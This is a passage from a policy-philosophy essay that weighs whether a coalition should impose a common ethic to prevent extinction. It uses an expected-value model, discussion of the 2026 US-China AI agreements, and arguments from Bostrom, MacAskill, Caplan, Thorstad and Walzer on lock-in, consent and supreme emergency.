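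Outside reviewers could also help judge when the danger has passed, since inspectors with jobs to protect may not judge this fairly. For instance, reviewers could secretly stage 100 harmless imitations of an illegal laboratory. If inspectors find 60 of them and three real laboratories in the same year, there were probably about five real ones (3 / 0.6). If that estimate stays near zero for years while inspectors still find most of the imitations, the reviewers have good reason to recommend ending some of the powers. The reviewers should not come from the inspectorate or the group that designed it, and inspectors should have no say in whether reviewers are reappointed.

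### The American and Chinese agreements of 2026

The U.S. and Chinese governments have very different political values and are competing to lead in AI. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that they had set up a dialogue on its risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. The two announcements otherwise had almost the same content, so each government could use words that suited its own public.

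In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents. He also said that their approaches "will not always converge" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

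Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account was more general. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi said the countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. If Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement extends one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

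This is narrow agreement in Sunstein's sense. The two governments did not need a shared view of democracy to reach it. A Chinese official may want human control to protect the Communist Party's command of the army, and an American one may want it so that a court can hold an officer responsible. Both also have a selfish reason to prevent a war that neither government chose.

The agreements bind the two governments very little. The September announcements promised talks and a way to report incidents, but set no limit on what either side may build. Bessent described no inspectors or penalties in November, and did not define a "major" operation. The rule on human involvement would also be hard to check. An officer who approves a computer-recommended target every ten seconds is involved, but has little time to judge. A foreign observer could hardly tell how much thought the officer gave each one.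 In Rawls's terms, the arrangement looks like a *modus vivendi*, which either government might abandon if it gained a decisive lead.

The US and China kept competing around the time of the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected and that the latter threatened countermeasures. Bessent maintained that the military agreement had nothing to do with this competition. That may be true of a rule that burdens neither side much, but it is less likely to be true of any rule that would slow one of them down.

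A stronger agreement would have to give both governments something they want. MacAskill suggests that the United States could promise to share the benefits of superintelligence and respect Chinese sovereignty if China let it lead the most dangerous stage of development. He argues that a guaranteed 80 per cent of an enormous gain is much better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it and a 20 per cent chance of nothing. The two sides could check compliance by tracking computer chips and researchers. But China would have to trust the United States to keep its promise once it had become far stronger. The Soviet Union had much the same objection to the Baruch Plan. Smaller steps that each side can observe and reverse, such as matching limits on new power stations, require less trust. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

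## When would survival outweigh the loss of diversity?

Some governments in the coalition may still want the single public ethic after every member has agreed to a ban. They can point out that a civilisation that dies out can't correct its values. Their opponents can answer that survivors could be stuck with bad values forever. Who is right depends on how much safety the ethic would add, how likely it is to become permanent, and how much worse the future would be if it did.

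### A simple model

A simple model can combine these quantities. None of the authors in this debate proposed it, and its numbers are only illustrations. It uses four:

- *r* is the chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation if the world does not converge.
- *s* is the chance of the same catastrophe if the world does converge.
- *q* is the chance that the convergence becomes permanent.
- *c* is the fraction of an open future's value that a permanently converged future keeps.

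Count an open future as 1 and a destroyed one as 0. Without convergence, the expected value is 1 − *r*. With convergence, civilisation survives with probability 1 − *s*, and its future is then worth 1 if the convergence ends and *c* if it does not. That gives (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*(1 − *c*)), so convergence is better when:

*q*(1 − *c*) < 1 − (1 − *r*)/(1 − *s*)

Suppose convergence would cut the risk from 20 to 10 per cent. The right-hand side is then 1 − 0.8/0.9, or 0.11. In the earlier example of two value systems, settling on one at once was worth 0.6 and keeping both was worth 0.8, so *c* is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Convergence is then worthwhile if its chance of becoming permanent is below 44 per cent. That limit falls to 22 per cent if a converged future keeps only half the value of an open one (*c* = 0.5), and to 6 per cent if it is as bad as an open future is good (*c* = −1).

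Halving the risk is a generous assumption. If the ethic worked only by halving the number of would-be attackers, it might remove about 8 per cent of the risk, as in the earlier log-uniform model. The risk would then fall only from 20 to 18.4 per cent, and the limit at *c* = 0.75 would be 8 per cent instead of 44.

But the model also overvalues the open future by assuming that it stays open. If a world without the common ethic had a 30 per cent chance of locking in something equally bad, the limit at *c* = 0.75 would rise from 44 to 71 per cent.

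### Comparing the ethic with a ban

The coalition does not have to choose between a common ethic and doing nothing. Suppose that a ban with inspections would cut the risk from 20 to 11 per cent, nine-tenths of the reduction that the ethic offers, and has a 2 per cent chance of growing into an equally bad permanent regime. If *c* is 0.75 and the ethic has a 20 per cent chance of becoming permanent, the options compare as follows:

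- Doing nothing is worth 0.8.
- The common ethic is worth 0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.25), or 0.855.
- The ban is worth 0.89 × (1 − 0.02 × 0.25), or 0.886.

The ethic is better than doing nothing but worse than the ban. The next table shows the highest chance of permanence at which the ethic is still the better choice. The last two columns compare it with a ban that provides half or nine-tenths as much safety.

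| Value of a locked-in future (*c*) | Against doing nothing | Against a ban with half the safety | Against a ban with nine-tenths of the safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 44 per cent | 24 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 0.5 | 22 per cent | 13 per cent | 4 per cent |
| −1 | 6 per cent | 5 per cent | 3 per cent |

Supporters who compare the ethic only with doing nothing credit it with safety that a ban would also provide. The safety it adds depends on how much danger would remain after the ban. If one percentage point would remain, the ethic would have to be almost certain to end for survival to outweigh the loss of diversity.

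### Survival first

Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" gives the classic argument for putting survival first. A utilitarian who wants to maximize expected total wellbeing, counting everyone who might ever live, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" (quoted in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*). Bostrom calculated that cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than ten million years. On that scale, even a 10,000-year convergence would sacrifice very little wellbeing, provided that it ended.

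Bostrom later turned this priority into a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Ord has the same priority. He puts a stage called existential security before the long reflection. The forum post *What is existential security* quotes his description of it as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low".

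Both philosophers would count a permanent, brutal world regime as an existential catastrophe, even if humanity survived under it. Maxipok is less clear about a permanent regime that is merely worse than an open future. If a locked-in future with *c* = 0.75 counts as OK, the rule favours convergence however likely it is to be permanent. If a slightly worse future counts as a catastrophe, the rule favours convergence only while the chance of permanence is below 11 per cent. Such a small difference in the quality of the future should not change the acceptable risk so much.

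MacAskill and Assadi (2026) make this objection in Forethought's *Against Maxipok*. In their example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but its permanent authoritarian control would make all future civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. Under Maxipok, the government is the better choice, even though it lowers the expected value from 0.99 to 0.95. They argue that the rule rests on the assumption that nearly all possible futures are either close to the best or close to worthless. The example proves that the rule can fail, but whether it does depends on the numbers. If the government removed a 10 per cent risk with the same loss of value, it would raise the expected value from 0.90 to 0.95.

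Bostrom also thinks the case for drastic measures depends on the size of the danger. In his paper on the vulnerable world, he writes that people who value living in a sovereign state may reasonably prefer a world government if the alternative is as terrible as a nuclear holocaust. In a passage that a commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes, he adds that the strength of the reason for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true. Someone who thinks the danger is half as likely might put the two risks in the model at 10 and 5 per cent. The limit at *c* = 0.75 would then be 21 per cent instead of 44.

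### Improving the futures in which people survive

MacAskill thinks improving the future is about as important as ensuring that humanity survives. By the rough figures in his introduction to the Forethought series, perfecting the future would do 36 times as much good as removing the risk of catastrophe. Raising the future's value from 10 to 12.5 per cent of the best feasible one would do as much good as making survival certain. He is less sure that people can improve the future's value, and he considers this doubt the best argument against his view.

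Two of his arguments reduce the value of preventing a catastrophe. The first, which he takes from the economist Philip Trammell, is that a world that needs saving is probably badly coordinated or vulnerable, so its future after the rescue is likely to be worse than average. If rescued worlds are worth half as much as worlds that were never in danger, the limit at *c* = 0.75 falls from 44 per cent to about 24 per cent.

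He makes the other argument in a later Forethought essay. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If these replacements were as good as humanity on average, preventing extinction would be worth perhaps 75 per cent less than if nothing replaced us. The limit at *c* = 0.75 would then be only 11 per cent. These guesses are far less certain than the fact that extinction would kill everyone now alive, which is reason enough for most people to prevent it.

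The coalition could also take encouragement from MacAskill's low estimate for the future. If an open future will probably achieve only 10 per cent of what is possible, an ethic with a 20 per cent chance of securing the best future would be worth twice as much, even if it achieved nothing the rest of the time. In the model, *c* would be 2, and permanence would be a reason to adopt the ethic. MacAskill rejects this kind of plan. He thinks people have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and that committing to one vision today would be "a great mistake". The disagreement is about whether anyone can justify the 20 per cent figure.

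### Caplan's warning about world government

Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 collection of essays on global catastrophic risks warned against one proposed remedy, world government. In a passage reprinted on the economics site Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He feared that exaggerated worries about doomsday would become the reason for creating a world government, and suggested that "unification itself is the greater threat".

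An earlier extract on Econlib (2005) adds that totalitarian states cannot simply shut out the example of freer countries, because they must either let their future leaders learn from those countries or fall behind them. A world government would not face this dilemma. The chapter accordingly gives a 25 per cent chance of lasting totalitarianism if the number of countries falls to one, and 0.1 per cent if it never falls.

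If the coalition's plan had a 25 per cent chance of ending this way, it would be better than doing nothing only if the resulting regime kept more than 56 per cent of the value of an open future. Hardly anyone would value totalitarian rule that highly. But Caplan admits that his figures are guesses, and a regime that lasts a thousand years may still end. A common ethic without a common government would also leave separate armies and police forces in place.

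*Stable totalitarianism*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of a lasting totalitarian regime arising in the next century or so below 1 per cent. Its rough calculation gives a would-be permanent dictator only a 5 per cent chance of success, partly because the rest of the world would resist. That resistance would disappear if the rest of the world had already joined the coalition. The article's estimate assumes the world stays on its present course, whereas *q* is the chance of permanence once the coalition has adopted its ethic, so *q* could be much higher. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that controlling global dangers may require strong international institutions, which totalitarians could capture, and it does not know how to balance the two risks.

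Caplan also argues that inaction is underrated. Countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich, while some that waged "total war" on it starved. This is a useful warning about panic, but people survived poverty and could compare the results, whereas nobody could do so after a pathogen that killed everyone.

### Does the danger end?

By promising to stop when the danger passes, the coalition assumes that it will. Carl Sagan used the term "time of perils" for the years when a civilisation has dangerous technology but has not yet learned to control it. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that this period will be short.

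He starts from a model in which every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The future is worth (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries, which is 4 centuries at a risk of 20 per cent and 999 at 0.1 per cent. Halving the risk for one century adds half a century's value, whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent. High risk therefore does not by itself make prevention more valuable, because if humanity is saved this century, it will probably die out in a later catastrophe.

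Prevention becomes far more valuable if the danger soon ends. If the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts for 20 centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces that chance every day for a year. The first should do everything possible to survive the weekend, but the second should mostly try to make the remaining days good ones.

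If the danger never ends, the coalition has an argument against temporary measures. At a constant risk of 20 per cent a century, the world has a 33 per cent chance of surviving five centuries. Halving the risk for only the first century raises this to 37 per cent, while halving it for all five raises it to 59 per cent. On Thorstad's formula, a world that held the risk at 10 per cent for ever could expect 9 centuries' worth of value instead of 4, so even permanent convergence would be better than doing nothing if *c* were above 0.44. The ban does better here too. If it could hold the risk at 11 per cent, an open world could expect about 8 centuries' worth of value, and the common ethic would be preferable only if *c* were above 0.9.

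How the danger might end therefore matters. In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability ends when people can afford protection that keeps the damage acceptable, or when they lose the ability to make the weapon. If neither happens, the world is permanently vulnerable. Unlike a curriculum, a vaccine against the pathogen would give the emergency a natural end.

One of two broader reasons for optimism that Thorstad examines is that humanity may grow wiser, partly by becoming more united. A country with 5 per cent of the world's people that cares only about its own population ignores 95 per cent of the harm from extinction. Joining a world union would make prevention at most twenty times as important to it, and Thorstad thinks the required fall in risk is far larger than that could explain. This is a good reply to the hope that unity will make governments care enough, but it leaves out that united governments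 would also have less reason to race each other to build weapons.

The second reason comes from a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which people spend more of their income on safety as they get richer. In the model, the risk may rise at first but eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas the worst threats come from new technology, which may include safety technology. For example, technology that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Countries also tend to leave one another to pay for global safety.

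He sets aside the further possibility that advanced AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. This may be the quickest way to end the danger, but it is close to what opponents of lock-in fear. Anyone who expects safety to come this way cannot assume that lock-in is unlikely.

### Supreme emergency

Some philosophers would reject this kind of calculation altogether. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, cutting its probability by a tenth of a percentage point saves eight million lives on average. The calculation would therefore favour a government killing a million innocent people to achieve that cut.

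The political philosopher Michael Walzer set a much stricter standard in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He thought that a government may override the rights of innocent people only in what Churchill called a "supreme emergency". The danger must be imminent and extreme, such as conquest by the Nazis, with no other way to avert it. He believed that Britain may have met this standard when it began bombing German cities, because it was fighting almost alone and had no other means of attack. It no longer did once the United States and the Soviet Union had joined the war, and most of the German civilians killed in the raids died after that. He also thought that leaders are guilty of a wrong even when the exception is justified.

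A pathogen that could kill everyone is an extreme enough danger for Walzer's standard. If inspectors learn that a group is about to release one, the standard would probably allow them to search houses without a warrant. It would not allow the common curriculum, which is too slow to prevent an imminent danger because children take many years to grow up. If the danger is distant enough for the curriculum to work, other measures can be tried first.

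Walzer's standard is harder to apply if the danger lasts. Writing about nuclear weapons in the same book, he concluded that supreme emergency had become a permanent condition. He reluctantly accepted the threat to destroy cities as a way of coping with that condition, but held that governments must keep looking for a way out. A coalition that faced a permanent danger could claim a permanent exception on the same grounds. The main restraint on the coalition would then be Walzer's requirement to look for alternatives, which has little force if the coalition alone decides whether an alternative is good enough.

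### Consent

A permanent ethic would also bind people who never agreed to it, including everyone born after its adoption. Today, people who dislike their government's values can sometimes leave. A central objection in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* is that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". The argument comes from a supporter of globalisation, so it does not depend on attachment to national sovereignty. It applies less if separate countries enforce a common ethic with varying strictness, but the coalition wants to reduce that variation.

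Supporters can reply that extinction also overrides everyone's consent. The victims of a pandemic do not agree to die, and a government that refuses to act exposes people who would have accepted some restrictions. This is a sound reply to the view that a single refusal should block every measure, because that view would let one person expose the whole world to the pathogen.

The reply is less useful for defending the ethic, because it does not show that every means of preventing extinction is equally acceptable. Nearly everyone could agree to a rule against making the pathogen, including people who would never agree to let officials choose their children's moral education. Someone who cares about consent should therefore prefer the ban to both the ethic and inaction. But if the ethic were the only way to survive, most people might accept it, and those who refused would be asking everyone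 else to die for their principles.

### Whose values, and who chooses them?

Even if everyone agreed to adopt a common ethic, they would still need a way to choose one. Suppose that 40 per cent of people favour ethic A, 35 per cent favour B and 25 per cent favour C. The supporters of A and B have C as their second choice, and the supporters of C prefer B to A. The result depends on the procedure:

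- If the ethic with the most first choices wins, the world adopts A.
- If the two leading ethics go to a run-off, B wins by 60 to 40.
- If voters compare the ethics two at a time, C beats A by 60 to 40 and B by 65 to 35.

Each procedure is a reasonable way to find out what people want, but none has a special claim to identify humanity's values. The officials who chose the procedure could decide the outcome. They would also have to decide whether countries or individuals vote, and whether anyone speaks for children and future generations. An ordinary election raises some of the same problems, but the losers can try again in a few years.

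People who propose convergence usually expect the world to converge on their own values. Huxley wanted UNESCO to adopt a philosophy he wrote himself, and Russell in 1945 wanted the United States to lead the confederation. This affects how they judge the risk of making those values permanent, since a person who is sure of an ethic sees little harm in keeping it for ever.

The example of the two value systems, in which the coalition has an even chance of learning which is right, shows how large the effect is. If an official is 80 per cent sure of system A, settling on it at once is worth 0.8 to her, and keeping both systems alive is worth 0.9. Her *c* is therefore 0.89, and even a permanent convergence would lose no more than the 0.11 that halving the risk allows. If she were any surer, she would favour convergence even if it were certain to be permanent. A critic might agree with her about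 all the facts about the pathogen but give A only a 30 per cent chance of being right. That critic would put *c* at about 0.35 and accept at most a 17 per cent chance of permanence.

Opponents may be biased as well, since people who are comfortable with their own traditions have a motive to believe that the danger is small. Both sides could test themselves by imagining that a rival would write the shared ethic. A minister who would support a common curriculum only if her own country drafted it is relying largely on confidence in her own values.

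In a 1958 exchange with the philosopher Sidney Hook in The New Leader, Bertrand Russell said that he would accept worldwide communist rule if the only alternative was human extinction in a nuclear war. He detested communism, but he expected a tyranny to soften with time, as earlier ones had. Hook thought that free people could reasonably risk destruction to avoid totalitarian rule. Russell's expectation was plausible for a regime that depended on mortal leaders and human soldiers. If automated guardians could keep a tyranny in place indefinitely, he would have needed to believe that life under it was still worth having to defend the same choice.
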